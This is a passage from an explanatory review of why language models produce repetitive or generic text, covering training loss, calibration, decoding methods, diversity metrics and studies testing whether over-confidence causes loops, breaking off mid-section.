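# Over-confident language models and repetitive, generic text: the argument, the remedies and the evidence

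## How language models are trained and how they choose words

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to every possible next word in a text. Chatbots and translation systems use such a model to write one word at a time. They pick a word, add it to the text and run the model again. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have reported that the resulting text can repeat itself or use stock phrases. One long-standing explanation is that training makes the models give too much probability to the next words they rank highest.

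In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) show a model looping. They gave it a passage that breaks off just before a crash. The model continued "We're going to crash. We're going to crash. We're going to crash", and repeated the sentence for the rest of the output.

Stock phrases were a familiar problem in early chatbots. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top-ranked reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", well ahead of "Twenty-five". "I don't know" also ranked first when the model was asked its name and what it was doing. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) defines a generic reply roughly as one that fits many contexts equally well.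 Such failures are usually called text degeneration, a term that goes back to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) and covers loops, bland text and incoherence in the output of models that predict human text well.

### From text to probabilities

Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of tokens, and at each step the model gives each a probability of coming next. Together, these probabilities are the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which their model gives "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities add up to 1, so the four words can serve as a complete toy vocabulary.

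The network produces one unrestricted score per token, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 1.70, 1.42, 0.63 and 0 have exponentials of about 5.5, 4.1, 1.9 and 1, which sum to 12.5, and dividing each by that sum gives the four probabilities above. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

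Language models are trained on text that people wrote. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that follows. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, it is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The program then adjusts the network to lower the loss. The adjustment pushes the correct token's logit up in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability. If the text continues with "all", the pushes are +0.56 for "all" and −0.33, −0.15 and −0.08 for the other three tokens.

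These pushes cancel when the model's probability for a word equals the word's frequency after the phrase. If "all" follows the phrase 44 times in 100 and the model gives it a probability of 0.44, it receives 44 upward pushes of 0.56 and 56 downward pushes of 0.44. More generally, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) state in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the expected loss is lowest only when the model's distribution equals the true one. So with unlimited text and a flexible enough network, a model cannot lower its expected loss by being more confident than the frequencies justify.

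During training, a language model makes each prediction from human-written text, but when it generates text, its own earlier choices become part of the context. A poor choice therefore alters every later prediction. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, describe how small errors can accumulate this way. For example, a model that has just written the same sentence twice is continuing a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

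Developers call this first, very large round of training "pretraining". Chat models then go through supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss on example answers to questions and instructions.

### Entropy, log loss and calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and a distribution with low entropy is called sharp. Entropy is calculated by multiplying each probability by minus its logarithm and adding up the results. The toy distribution has an entropy of 1.21. The maximum for four tokens is 1.39, reached when all four are equally likely, while a distribution of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.17.

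Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, while log loss also depends on what people actually wrote. Log loss is the average cross-entropy on human text that the developers kept out of training. Suppose that in 100 such passages people continued "So long and thanks for" with "all" 44 times, "the" 33 times, "your" 15 times and "that" 8 times. The toy model's log loss is then 1.21, the same as its entropy. A second model gives the same words probabilities of 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02. Its entropy is lower, at 0.95, but its log loss is higher, at 1.32, because its loss is large each time someone writes "your" or "that".

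Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss. It is 3.4 for the first model and 3.7 for the second, while a model that gave all four tokens equal probability would score 4. Researchers also compute the perplexity of *generated* text, but a low value there doesn't mean the text is good. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, joined random picks from the ten most frequent four-word sequences in a set of Wikipedia articles. The resulting nonsense had a perplexity of 4.5 under the language model GPT-2, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs.

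Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In the example that Guo and colleagues use, 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. The first toy model gives "all" 0.44 and is right 44 times in 100, so it is calibrated. The second gives "all" 0.58 and is still right only 44 times, which makes it over-confident by 14 percentage points. To sum up many predictions in one number, researchers sort them into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins. The result is the expected calibration error. In its usual form it looks only at the top prediction, so a model can do well on it and still misjudge the rest of the vocabulary. It also says little about skill: a model that ignored the context and always gave each word its overall frequency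 in the language would be well calibrated and useless. (A related notion, entropy calibration, compares a model's entropy on its own text with its log loss on human text.)

### Choosing a token

A decoding method uses the distribution to pick the next token. Different methods can produce very different texts from the same predictions. The table shows how likely each token in the toy vocabulary is to be picked under several methods.

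| Method | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it can miss a text that is more probable as a whole. Suppose the first token is "all" with probability 0.44 or "the" with probability 0.33, and the best next token has probability 0.40 after "all" and 0.90 after "the". Greedy decoding picks "all", and its pair has a probability of 0.44 × 0.40, or 0.18. The best pair starting with "the" has a probability of 0.33 × 0.90, or 0.30. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts at once. With a beam of two, it extends both "all" and "the" and finds the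 better pair. In practice it adds log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. Every extra token lowers the sum, which favours short outputs, so beam search often divides the sum by a power of the text's length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends beam search for translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines what the output should be.

Plain sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A real vocabulary has a long tail of improbable tokens whose probabilities add up. If the tail holds a tenth of the probability at every step, a text of 20 tokens has an 88% chance of containing at least one token from it. Holtzman and colleagues blame this tail for the incoherence of sampled text.

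The temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it, but the ranking of the tokens by probability stays the same. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Truncated sampling removes the tail entirely. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p. In the toy case, "all" and "the" total only 0.77, so top-p with a threshold of 0.9 also keeps "your". If one token instead has a probability of 0.92, top-p with the same threshold keeps only that token, while top-k with k = 2 also keeps the second most probable one.

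If truncation sets the probability of "that" to zero, a single human text in which "that" comes next makes the log loss infinite. Researchers therefore need to compare decoding methods with measures that work on the finished text.

### Measuring bad output

The most direct measure of looping counts repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Welleck and colleagues divide the number of different n-grams by the total number of n-grams and subtract the result from one. "We're going to crash", written three times, contains nine four-word runs, only four of them different, so the score is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. The full output scored 0.79, and human text in their tests averaged 0.006. Holtzman and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts a text as stuck only if a phrase of at least two tokens occurs three or more times at the very end.

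Both counts miss repetition that is reworded. Galetzka and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions that *Pulp Fiction* came out in 1994 and gets the reply "Did you know that the movie was released in 1994?" The counts also miss generic text such as "I don't know", because it repeats nothing.

The type-token ratio is the number of different tokens divided by the total number of tokens. The three crash sentences have four different words out of twelve, a ratio of 0.33. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a ratio of about 0.74 in 96-token stretches of human text. They use the measure because it tends to agree with readers' preferences, but warn that a high value does not guarantee quality. Words picked at random from a dictionary would score close to 1 without making sense.

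For chatbots, it is more informative to measure whether different prompts get different answers. Li and colleagues introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 to do this. Distinct-1 is the number of different words across all of a system's replies, divided by the total number of words. Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words, divided by the same total. For example, the three replies "I don't know", "I don't know" and "Twenty-five" contain seven words in total, with four different words and two different pairs, so distinct-1 is 0.57 and distinct-2 is 0.29.

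Length distorts all these ratios, because a longer text has more occasions to reuse "the" and "of". Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, drew texts of different lengths from one fixed word distribution, and the distinct score still fell sharply as the texts grew. A system can therefore raise its score by giving shorter answers. They propose instead dividing the number of different words by the number expected at that length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports a score that adds up the shares of different n-grams. News articles by journalists, about 450 words long, scored 2.64, while GPT-4's summaries of them, about 55 words long, scored 3.12. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the journalists write more repetitively than the model, which is hard to believe, so comparisons are safe only between texts of similar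 length.

MAUVE instead compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed it to detect both text that people would not write and human-like text that the model fails to produce. A separate language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A clustering program sorts the embeddings into groups, and the shares of human and machine texts in each group form two distributions, P and Q. The measure then mixes P and Q in varying proportions and computes how far each lies from the mixture. These distances trace a curve, and the area under it is the score, which lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only if P and Q are identical.

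Its weak point is the embedding. He and colleagues replaced ten tokens of human texts with random ones. With embeddings from GPT-2, the default, damage at the start of the texts lowered the score only from 0.961 to 0.949, while the same damage at the end lowered it to 0.005. With another model's embeddings, damage at the start lowered it to 0.037. Some embedding models also process only the beginning of a long text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists five from an earlier study that by default stop after 75 to 256 tokens. A loop that begins after the cutoff would not affect the score.

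### Sharpness, over-confidence and repetition

Discussions of degeneration often confuse sharp distributions, over-confident distributions and repetitive text. A distribution is sharp when most of its probability is on a few words. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92 after "The capital of France is" has a sharp distribution there, and it should. It is over-confident only if the predictions it makes with probability 0.92 are right less than 92% of the time. A distribution can also be over-confident without being sharp. If people used the four words in the toy example equally often, the model that gives "all" a probability of 0.44 would be over-confident about that word, even though the distribution's entropy is close to the maximum.

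How repetitive a text is depends on the decoding method as well as on the model. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it picks "all" at a probability of 0.44 just as it would at 0.94. Raising the temperature flattens every distribution but keeps the tokens in the same order, so a greedy loop would continue word for word. Sharp distributions do not necessarily cause loops either. When Carlsson and colleagues trained models to put most of their probability on a single token, the models' output under greedy decoding became less repetitive.

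## The argument that over-confidence makes text repetitive and generic

The over-confidence explanation comes from research on chatbots. In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) studied why chatbots so often replied "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". The chatbots of the time were sequence-to-sequence models, in which one network, the encoder, turns the user's message into a list of numbers, and a second, the decoder, writes the reply from those numbers one token at a time.

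Researchers had already offered three explanations for generic replies. Some blamed a lack of variability and fed the decoder random numbers along with the message. Jiang and de Rijke object that the extra diversity comes from the random numbers and leaves the model itself no better. Li and colleagues blamed the objective, because the most probable reply to a message is often one that is common after any message. They therefore subtracted from each reply's score part of its log-probability regardless of the message. Others blamed a weak input signal and strengthened the attention mechanism, which gives the decoder access to the individual words of the message. Jiang and de Rijke added a fourth explanation, over-confidence, meaning that the decoder puts too much probability on a few tokens.

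They also describe how the damage could spread, which they call a "snowball effect". The message enters the decoder at the start, and its influence fades as the reply gets longer. The decoder's own earlier tokens then matter more, so a bad distribution at one step leads to worse ones later.

Jiang and de Rijke's evidence is a single example. They trained one model without attention and one with it, gave both the same message about recognising the brilliance in everyone, and plotted the ten highest probabilities at each step of the reply. In both plots the top probability tended to grow from step to step. The model without attention began to repeat itself, and the model with attention produced the irrelevant word "overlapping" near the end. The distributions were sharp, but Jiang and de Rijke did not check how often such predictions were right, so the plots cannot show over-confidence. Rising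 probabilities are also normal inside a stock phrase, because "know" is likely to follow "I don't". Jiang and de Rijke present the idea as a hypothesis, and say that nobody had yet published a test of whether lowering a model's confidence makes its replies more diverse.

In *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) make the broader claim that an overfitted model often puts most of its probability on a few candidates, and that in language generation this leads to "repetitive or frequently occurring but unrelated text". They cite earlier papers for this, but their own experiments score translations and summaries and don't count repetitions.

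Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards the model for putting as much probability as possible on the token that came next in each training text.
2. The model therefore becomes over-confident, especially about frequent tokens.
3. When the model generates text, the decoding method picks these favoured tokens even where they don't fit the context.
4. Each pick becomes part of the context and makes the next favoured token more probable still, until the text is generic or repeats itself.

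### Where over-confidence could come from

The first step is correct for a single training example. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the cross-entropy loss rewards only the token that came next. Over many examples, though, the pushes from different continuations balance out at the true frequencies. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, give the short proof that the expected loss is lowest at the true distribution and nowhere else. If p is the true probability of each token and q is the model's, the expected loss is

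−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can change. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q equals p everywhere and positive otherwise. Over-confidence therefore raises the expected loss. For "So long and thanks for", the over-confident toy model's log loss is higher than the calibrated model's by this divergence, which is about 0.1.

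Real networks cannot represent every distribution, because they compress each context into a list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary. Each word also has a list of numbers, called its embedding, and Saunshi and colleagues show that the best such model's predictions have the same average embedding as the true distribution. Many distributions share that average, and by a standard result in statistics the softmax function yields the one with the highest entropy. This limitation therefore makes predictions too spread out rather than too sharp.

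That leaves finite data as the source of over-confidence. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, rewrites the training loss as a sum over distinct contexts, each with the frequencies of the tokens that followed it. The loss is lowest when the model matches these frequencies exactly, giving zero probability to every token that never followed the context. If a context occurs only once, the token that followed it gets a probability of 1. Softmax never produces exactly 0 or 1, so the loss keeps falling as the logits move apart. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the correct token's logit exceeds each of the others by g. The loss is then log(1 + 49,999e^−g), which is 0.015 when g is 15 and 0.0001 when g is 20.

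Thrampoulidis considers it practically impossible for every context in a training set to have a single continuation. This is surely right for short contexts, but long ones rarely repeat, so most have only one. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) compared recent Reddit posts and scientific papers with the Pile, an older collection of 334 billion tokens. The Pile contained 95% of the two-token sequences in the new texts but only 2% of the ten-token sequences. Current models use contexts of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of those are unique.

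*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indicates how over-confident a model would be if it fit its training data exactly. For each token in a sample of human text, the paper finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the Pile and looks up what followed it there. For more than half of the tokens, the Pile contained only one continuation, which matched the human text about 75% of the time. A model that copied the Pile would be 100% confident for these tokens but right only about 75% of the time.

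Neural networks do not keep a separate record for each context, though. What they learn from one context also changes their predictions for similar ones, and they memorise individual passages more readily when they train on them repeatedly. Most pretraining makes a single pass over a very large collection, as *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes. In a single pass, the model makes each prediction before it has trained on that text, so a lower loss reflects better predictions of new text. On a second pass, the model can also lower its loss by reproducing what followed the first time. (The line is not perfectly sharp, because large collections contain copies: Merrill and colleagues found 2.4% of the Pile's validation documents, cut to 1,000 tokens, word for word in its training set.)

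In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models for many passes over 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. The training loss kept falling, but the loss on held-out text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports results for a 336-million-parameter model trained for 32 passes over 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its held-out loss rose from a low of 4.89 after about five passes to 7.61 at the end, which means the (geometric) average probability of the correct token fell from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 2,000. A few passes do not cause this harm. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports overfitting with 128 passes but none with four.

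*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) found that as training on the same texts continued, the held-out loss on high-entropy tokens first fell and then rose markedly. Several continuations are plausible at these tokens, so putting all the probability on one of them raises the loss most there. The pattern therefore fits over-confidence, although a rising loss could also mean that the model ranks the tokens worse than before.

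The first half of the argument therefore applies mainly to models trained repeatedly on little data, which can happen in supervised fine-tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that fine-tuning with the cross-entropy loss should also produce calibrated models if the examples are representative of the task. Research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) indicates that, in practice, pretrained models are generally well calibrated on next tokens but become less so with the further training that turns them into chatbots.

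### Whether the loss favours frequent words

A model that memorises a passage becomes confident in whatever token came next, common or rare, so memorisation does not explain why a model would be over-confident about frequent tokens in particular. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, offer a different explanation, which they call loss imbalance. For each token, they add up the loss over all the places where that token is the correct one. They assume that the average loss per occurrence is about the same for every token, so frequent tokens have a larger total loss. They argue that this makes the model favour frequent tokens and become over-confident about them.

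They support the argument with counts from a chatbot. It began 74% of its replies to validation messages and 72% of its replies to test messages with "i", but only 14% of the human replies in the training data began that way. The tokens "'m" and "not" each made up about 5% of the chatbot's output and about 1% of the human replies.

However, giving frequent tokens more weight also makes a model's probabilities match the frequencies. Suppose that "yes" follows a context 90 times and "no" follows it 10 times. A model that starts with a probability of 0.5 for each has a loss of 0.69 per occurrence, which totals 62 for "yes" and 7 for "no". This imbalance raises the probability of "yes" until it reaches 0.9, where the upward and downward pushes cancel.

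By then the loss is 0.11 for each "yes" and 2.30 for each "no", and the rarer word has the larger total, 23 against 9.5. So the assumption of equal loss fails once a model has learned the frequencies. Merrill and colleagues saw the same tendency in real models, which had a lower loss when completing sequences that were more frequent in the training data. If a developer reweighted the loss so that "yes" and "no" counted equally, the model would learn a probability of 0.5 for each. Jiang and colleagues report that their own frequency-weighted loss produced more varied replies, but this doesn't show that the original probabilities were too high.

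The figure of 74% doesn't show over-confidence either. If a calibrated chatbot gave each possible first word a probability equal to its overall frequency in human replies, "i" would get 0.14, more than any other word. Greedy decoding, which Jiang and colleagues used, would then begin every reply with "i".

One of their side remarks fits the over-confidence argument better. The version of the model with the lowest training loss usually gave replies with very low diversity, so they used the distinct-1 score to decide when to stop training. But a model can reach a low training loss by learning real frequencies as well as by memorising the data.

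### Generic text from a calibrated model

Greedy decoding can produce repetitive text even from a model that is not over-confident. Suppose that at every step people write A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time, whatever came before. A model that assigns those probabilities is perfectly calibrated, and its distribution is not sharp, with an entropy of 0.64 nats out of a possible 0.69. Greedy decoding still picks A at every step, because A is always the more probable option.

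Searching for the most probable text as a whole would not help. Ten As in a row have a probability of (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, and every other sequence of ten letters is less probable. People would write at least one B 98% of the time, but that probability is split among many sequences.

A stock phrase can also be the most probable reply when far fewer people would use it. Suppose that 10% of people answer a question with "I don't know", and that 30 specific answers get 3% each. A calibrated model's distribution over the 31 replies is almost flat, with an entropy of 3.39 nats out of a maximum of 3.43. "I don't know" is still the most probable reply, although 90% of people would say something more specific. The problem here is always choosing the most probable reply, which is close to the explanation that Li and colleagues gave in 2015.

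Conversely, an overfitted model can write better text. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model Olmo3-7B on examples of step-by-step reasoning and kept the number of training updates fixed. After one pass over 51,200 examples, the model correctly answered 17% of the questions in three hard science and mathematics tests. After 32 passes over 1,600 examples, it correctly answered 39%, even though it had memorised its training data and its held-out loss was rising. Models trained for one pass finished 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% for models trained for 32 passes. Kopiczko and colleagues do not say how many of the unfinished answers were loops. But if over-confidence reliably caused loops, the heavily overfitted models should have finished fewer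 answers than the others.

### How sharpness affects each decoding method

Changing the temperature doesn't reorder the tokens by probability, so greedy decoding picks the same token at every step whatever the setting. If a model's only fault is that its logits are too far apart by a constant factor, correcting that fault will not change its greedy output.

Training can change greedy output only by changing which token ranks first at some step. So if a new training loss flattens a model's distributions and also stops its greedy loops, the flattening alone cannot explain the improvement.

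Sharpening the distributions can change which text beam search chooses, because beam search compares the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 0.6 or B with a probability of 0.4. After A, two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and after B, one token has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The best pair starting with A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, and the best pair starting with B has 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, so beam search with a beam width of two chooses the pair starting with B. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distributions and changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.29, so beam search chooses A as the first token, as greedy decoding would.

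In general, as the distributions get sharper, the greedy text takes up more of the total probability, until beam search chooses it. In the example, beam search avoids A at the original temperature but not at the lower one. This is a plausible way for over-confidence to do harm. Meister and colleagues, following a suggestion by Chorowski and Jaitly in 2017, write that over-confident predictions make it harder to recover from a poor choice of words.

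Sharpness matters most for sampling, which uses the probabilities directly. With the calibrated model that gives A a probability of 2/3, plain sampling produces ten As in a row 1.7% of the time, as often as people do. If overfitting raised the probability of A to 0.95, sampling would produce ten As in a row 60% of the time. Sampling also does badly when distributions are too flat. Meister and colleagues grouped translation models by entropy and scored their output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Greedy decoding scored between 32.8 and 33.6 in every group, while plain sampling's score fell from 26.0 in the sharpest group to 1.5 in the flattest.

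### The opposite diagnosis: distributions that are too broad

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, argue that the cross-entropy loss makes models too broad. They argue that models give too much probability to text that no person would write, and that this is why plain sampling produces nonsense. Cao and colleagues cite work from 2020 that also suggests models are too broad. In that work, a model's entropy matched its log loss at the start of a generated text but rose as the text grew longer, whereas the snowball effect would make it fall.

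The usual training loss is based on the probability a model gives to human text. It rises steeply if the model gives a human text almost no probability, but it hardly rises if the model gives a little probability to nonsense. Suppose a model puts 1% of its probability on impossible tokens at every step. This adds only 0.01 to its loss per token, but a sampled text of 500 tokens has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them. The model also has to give some probability to errors in the training data, which makes the problem worse.

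Zhang and colleagues therefore add a reverse cross-entropy, which scores the model's own text by how probable it is as human writing. A model could minimize this loss alone by always writing the single most probable human text, so they mix it with the usual loss. The usual loss gets a weight of η, between 0 and 1, and the reverse loss gets a weight of 1 − η.

Nobody knows the probability that a human would write a given text, so Zhang and colleagues derive an approximation that needs only the training data. Their method, MixCE, multiplies each token's contribution to the training update by η + (1 − η)q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. With η at 0.1, a correct token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.91, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.11.

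MixCE makes the distributions sharper. In the example where people write A two-thirds of the time, the pushes cancel at 0.73 if η is 0.5 and at 0.91 if η is 0.1, instead of at 0.67. So MixCE would make a calibrated model over-confident, which is the fault Jiang and de Rijke wanted to remove. Zhang and colleagues accept this pull towards likely tokens because they think the models start out too broad. In their tests, GPT-2 gave human text a higher average probability than its own sampled text.

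The MixCE paper fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 with the usual loss and with MixCE, then generated up to 512 tokens by plain sampling. For the largest model on Wikipedia text, MixCE raised the MAUVE score from 0.75 to 0.95, although perplexity worsened from 18.2 to 23.4. Human raters compared the two versions of this model 315 times on each kind of text. On Wikipedia text, they preferred MixCE 135 times and the usual loss 85 times, with 95 ties. The result was similar for general web text (139 to 79), but raters showed no clear preference on stories written to a prompt (111 to 119).

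Much of the gain seems to come from removing improbable tokens, which truncated sampling also does. When Zhang and colleagues used top-p sampling and tuned p for each model, the large model's MAUVE score on Wikipedia text was 0.96 when trained with the usual loss and 0.97 with MixCE. They also found that differences in text length distort MAUVE. On fragments of exactly 100 tokens from the texts sampled without truncation, both versions scored 0.93. The human preferences are therefore better evidence for MixCE than the large difference in MAUVE.

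Both diagnoses can be true of the same model. Suppose people write A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and a model gives A a probability of 70%, B 20% and nonsense words 10% in total. The model is over-confident about A by ten percentage points. But its entropy is 0.80, higher than the human distribution's 0.67, even if we count all the nonsense as a single word. Plain sampling will produce nonsense 10% of the time, and greedy decoding will always write A.

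The fault that appears depends on the decoding method. Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding, saw dull replies and gave frequent tokens less weight in the loss. Zhang and colleagues used plain sampling, saw incoherent text and trained with MixCE, which gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Their MixCE-trained models still produced repetition loops under greedy decoding.

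## What a model's probabilities look like while it repeats itself

Jiang and de Rijke's evidence for over-confidence was a pair of plots for a single message. Later studies recorded models' word probabilities for thousands of texts, without retraining the models. These studies leave little doubt that a model gives very high probabilities to its next words once it is repeating itself, but they are much weaker evidence that over-confidence started the repetition.

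### Human text and generated text

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the openings of web pages and had it write up to 200 tokens. They collected 5,000 passages for each decoding method and calculated their perplexity under the same model. The average probability per token in the table is a geometric mean, which equals one divided by the perplexity.

| Text | Perplexity | Average probability per token | Passages ending in a loop |
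|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 28.9% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.04 | 0.2% |

The lower loop rate of beam search is partly an effect of length, since wider beams produced shorter texts.

Holtzman and colleagues also plotted the probability of each token in two texts with the same opening, one written by a person and one generated by beam search. The beam-search text repeated one long phrase about computer vision. In the human text, the probabilities jumped up and down, because people rarely write many predictable words in a row. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that a better search would not help, because the model already gives human text a much lower probability than the text that beam search finds. They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, an idea they take from the philosopher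 Paul Grice's maxims of conversation.

Greedy text would be more probable than human text even if the model were perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example, where people write A two-thirds of the time, a calibrated model gives human text a perplexity of 1.9 and the greedy text, which is all As, a perplexity of 1.5. The gap in the table is far larger, but it depends on how unpredictable human text is as well as on any fault in the model.

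Plain sampling doesn't favour the top-ranked tokens, so it gives a fairer comparison. If GPT-2 were over-confident in general, its sampled text would tend to have a lower perplexity than human text. Instead, the sampled text had a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 12.4 for human text. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to unlikely tokens, which create contexts that the model then continues badly.

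Welleck and colleagues had the model predict each next token from human text, so its own earlier output could not have affected the predictions. Its most probable token had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words that people actually wrote. These top predictions included 11,600 different tokens, while the human text had 18,900. When the model wrote its own continuations with greedy decoding, 43% of the n-grams were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

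These figures show that the top-ranked tokens are already repetitive and common before any loop begins. Welleck and colleagues blame the training loss, which they say leads the model to give too much probability to repeats and frequent words. But a calibrated model's top predictions would also be less varied than human text, just as a calibrated chatbot could rank "i" first at the start of every reply. Showing that the probabilities are wrong would require adding up the probability that the model gives to words from the preceding passage and comparing the average with 49%.

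### Confidence over the course of a story

Sampled stories allow a rough version of that check. In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019), See, Pappu and colleagues compared the smallest GPT-2 with the Fusion Model, a network built for writing stories. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Fusion Model's training data, which consisted of stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts. Each model then wrote 1,000 stories of 150 words for each of several values of k in top-k sampling.

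At k = 10, distinct words made up 42.4% of the words in the Fusion Model's stories, compared with 60.0% in human stories. Both models came close to the human figure as k approached the size of the vocabulary, where top-k sampling becomes the same as plain sampling. See and colleagues conclude that the models had learned how often people repeat words, and that decoding with a small k causes the repetition. The result counts against the claim that training with the usual loss makes models give too much probability to repeats, at least in texts as short as 150 words.

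See and colleagues also averaged the token probabilities at each position across the stories. When they fed the models human stories, this average rose slightly from beginning to end, probably because later words have more context to help predict them. In the models' own stories it rose faster, especially with smaller values of k. With k = 2, GPT-2 soon began repeating "I've always been a strong man", and the probabilities climbed as it repeated the phrase. The Fusion Model briefly broke out of its loop, which appears in the plot as a sudden dip in probability, and then started repeating itself again.

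GPT-2 had trained on 45 times as much data as the Fusion Model, yet at the same k, both models' probabilities rose at a similar rate. See and colleagues conclude that over-confidence is "largely governed by choice of k" and that more data is unlikely to cure it. By over-confidence they mean any high probability on a few tokens, and they did not check how often such predictions were right. Their comparison is still informative because the network stays the same while k changes. If the network's probabilities climb steeply at k = 2 and much less at large k, the climb must come from the text the network is continuing.

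Under plain sampling, the Fusion Model's stories were about as probable as human stories. GPT-2's were less probable than human stories, as in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, and See and colleagues do not settle why. Neither result suggests that the model was over-confident from the start.

### Repeating a sentence by hand

Holtzman and colleagues put repeated phrases into GPT-2's context and found that a phrase became more probable with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, long or short, and even for phrases made of random tokens. They describe this effect as a positive feedback loop.

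Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect, which they call self-reinforcement. They used a 750-million-parameter model trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, and fed each one to the model repeated up to 100 times in a row. Loops in the model's own output would have been harder to measure, because such loops often contain small changes from one copy to the next. Repeating the text themselves also let them test sentences that the model would never have written.

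They calculated three quantities for each copy of a sentence:

- The average token probability is the mean probability of the sentence's tokens.
- The rate of increase is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were in the first copy.
- The winner rate is the share of tokens that are more probable than in the first copy and also rank first, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

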